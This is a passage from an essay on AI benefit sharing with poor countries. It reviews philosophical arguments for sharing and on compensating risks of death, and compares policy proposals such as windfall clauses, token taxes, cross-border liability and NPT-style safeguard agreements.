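Another argument is based on luck. A child born in Sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, the lucky should help the unlucky, whoever caused the inequality. Some philosophers agree that the inequality is unfair but deny that people who have done no wrong have a duty to correct it. The argument also supports giving money as much as giving technology. Gabriel and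 Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries are not transferring enough money, and that technology has an unusually large effect on people's opportunities. Their answer supports sharing whatever helps most, and in some villages paying a nurse would help more than providing technology.

The fourth argument is that AI companies owe something back because they rely on centuries of mathematics and on today's public schools, roads, miners and data. Nozick held that people owe nothing for benefits they receive without seeking them, but AI companies actively collect public knowledge and profit from it. It is harder to show that everyone contributed, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention fishers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands as hard cases. They concede that the argument may cover everyone only if humanity also owns natural resources in common, but they think sharing with everybody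 is the practical solution because no one can trace each contribution. The claim is easier to establish for Congolese tantalum miners and Ugandan data labellers, whose contributions we can identify.

The last argument is about the rules of the world economy, which people can't opt out of. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries, and whoever seizes power in a poor country can sell its oil or minerals. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think those who benefit from unjust rules share a duty to repair the damage. They accept that rich governments may have the main responsibility, and that reforming trade and redistributing wealth would be more direct remedies.

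Gabriel and Kasirzadeh intend these arguments together to create a strong but rebuttable presumption. They do not work out how much each person is owed, and they allow inventors to receive more than others, rejecting only an exclusive right to the benefits. They also leave open how to share the benefits, and ordinary markets may be enough for some technologies.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from a technology from claims to a say in how it is governed and to protection against its risks. They think these other claims are probably valid too, but they don't defend them. The company in our case could therefore satisfy the claim to benefit by giving every pupil an excellent tutor, while giving the country no say and doing nothing about the pandemic risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list exposure to risk as a possible further reason for payment, but they don't develop the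 idea.

### Whether benefits can pay for a risk of death

Economists often measure a loss by the smallest sum that would fully compensate for it. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, points out that no sum would compensate someone for immediate death, because the dead can't use money. Economists avoid this difficulty by compensating everybody for a small risk instead, but Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance.

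Broome imagines that a computer has sealed in a box the names of the people a project will kill. While the box is shut, everyone may accept a small payment for the risk. If someone opens it, the people named will refuse any amount. The same people die in both cases, so Broome doesn't see how keeping the box shut can make the project acceptable. He adds that people may ignore a risk as small as one in ten million, in which case a government could kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and count their deaths as costing nothing.

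Broome's examples involve deaths that will certainly happen, whereas in our case the box would almost certainly be empty. Many people would sensibly accept a one-in-a-million risk for a benefit they valued, just as they accept the risk of driving to a shop. This becomes less plausible as the risk grows. The lecture *How to value a person's life* explains that money is worth less to people who are less likely to live to spend it, so a very high risk of death may be impossible to compensate. A tutor could reasonably compensate someone for a tiny risk, but not for the 33% chance of extinction in Jones's model.

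Broome thinks some projects that kill people are not wrong. He compares money with roses. No number of roses would compensate someone for a major loss, which shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money can measure more than roses can, but it can't measure life and death, so whether a deadly project is justified has to be decided in some other way.

The comparison is easier when the benefit is also measured in lives. If 1% of people in the country die each year, a medical tool that prevented one in 10,000 of those deaths would offset a one-in-a-million risk of death for the average person. A somewhat better tool would leave people safer overall. But this wouldn't excuse the company from taking easy precautions. If two more weeks of testing would have removed the danger, people could have had the tool without the risk.

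### Arrangements that would change the division

Several proposals would give poor countries more of AI's benefits or more protection from its dangers.

| Arrangement | Who would pay | Has anyone adopted it? | Which loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI resources, access or profits | AI companies and richer governments | Only piecemeal | Mostly late benefits |
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | No known case | Late benefits |
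| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | No known case | Neither directly |
| Fund for computing power | Donor governments | Within rich countries and regions | Late benefits |
| Liability across borders | Companies, insurers or states | For satellites, not for AI | Catastrophe |
| Access in exchange for safeguards | Suppliers, and governments that apply the safeguards | For nuclear technology, not for AI | Potentially both |

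*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that could be shared: the resources needed for AI, access to AI systems, and the profits. Some motives for sharing are generous, such as inclusive growth and technological self-determination, while others are strategic. For example, the United States could win customers from China or, as Dennis and colleagues suggest, make access conditional on common safety rules. Self-interest makes sharing more likely, but a country of little strategic value may get less.

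Rich countries could also share defensive AI that strengthens cybersecurity or detects new pandemics. This might be a fairer return for our hypothetical country than a tutor, because it reduces the danger that the release created. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more sceptical, because such schemes can reproduce dependence and have a mixed record in global health. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 governments, proposes binding access rights and continuity clauses. These might protect foreign users against an order like the one in June 2026 if the United States accepted them.

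In 2020 O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for instance those above 1% of the world's output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, so the promise costs a company almost nothing today. If a company earned $400 billion above the threshold and gave away a fifth of it, the fund would have $80 billion, or about $10 for each person in the world, enough to pay for two years of the tutor. But the money would come only after the company had succeeded, and a company whose AI caused a disaster first might have no windfall to share. The promise also wouldn't make the model any safer.

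Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the tokens, or units of text, that a model processes. The country where people use the AI would collect it, even if the model ran elsewhere. Cloud companies would check how many tokens the AI company had billed, apply a standard rate if the check failed, and inspect the system as a last resort. Rates would vary between models and languages because some use more tokens than others.

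A low-income country would raise very little at first from a tax on AI use. If 100,000 of its 20 million people paid $5 a month for a chatbot, a 10% tax would bring in $600,000 a year, or 3 cents per person. The tax would also make AI more expensive for users if companies passed it on. And it wouldn't help the Philippines when an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with an AI agent. The bank's customers would be using the AI in the United States, so any tax would go to the US government.

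António Guterres has called for a global AI fund. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes several ways to support computing publicly, including national supercomputers, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers for commercial services. The US Department of Energy and a European joint programme already run public supercomputers. Vouchers would cost a low-income country much less than a data centre, but would leave it dependent on a foreign cloud. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would buy or develop AI systems for people the market neglects, with money from member states and development programmes. This could be more useful than computing power alone, because the body would also work with local businesses and governments to overcome other obstacles.

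An AI company would have a financial reason to prevent harm abroad if victims there could sue it. But multinational companies often escape liability for what they do in other countries, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note. Governments can agree on stricter rules, as they did for satellites in a 1972 treaty. It requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground abroad, even if the state was not careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

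Courts would still have to set a monetary value on deaths. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) proposes basing damages on how reasonable people respond to risks of death, much as economists estimate the value of a statistical life. If a court used the precautions that parents in Malawi can afford, it would award low damages for their children's deaths, the same problem that arose in the 1995 dispute over climate change. The court would do better to ask what precautions a reasonable AI company could afford.

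Liability should work reasonably well for moderate harms, but not for the largest ones. Even at $107,000 a life, the average value estimated for low-income countries, 62 million deaths would cost $6.6 trillion, more than eight times what the five American companies plan to invest in 2026. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount has little extra reason to avoid the worst disasters. Victims would also struggle to prove which model had helped make a virus. And the threat of lawsuits might lead companies to withdraw useful tools from small, unprofitable countries.

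Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

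Several proposals for AI contain a similar exchange. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing money and technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan in which countries would earn certification for meeting safety standards and would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A poor country without a capable regulator could fail to qualify and lose access to useful AI, unless other members paid to help it comply.

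The nuclear treaty's inspections mainly restrict the countries that receive the technology. Similar inspections would help stop criminals and governments from misusing exported AI, but Malawi also needs protection from mistakes at the companies that build frontier models. The United States and China would therefore have to open their own companies to inspection, which the treaty doesn't require of the nuclear powers' weapons programmes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further, proposing a joint international project to develop advanced AI, with rules for sharing the benefits among its members. The project would give smaller states some influence over development, although choosing staff by expertise and security checks could leave few places for people from the poorest countries.

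An agreement could also compensate poor countries for the benefits that caution delays. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and mentions benefit sharing as something that might help countries reach an agreement. During such a halt, rich governments could pay to install and adapt existing models in poor countries' clinics and schools. Many people there would then get today's tools sooner than they otherwise would, even if some new medicines came later.
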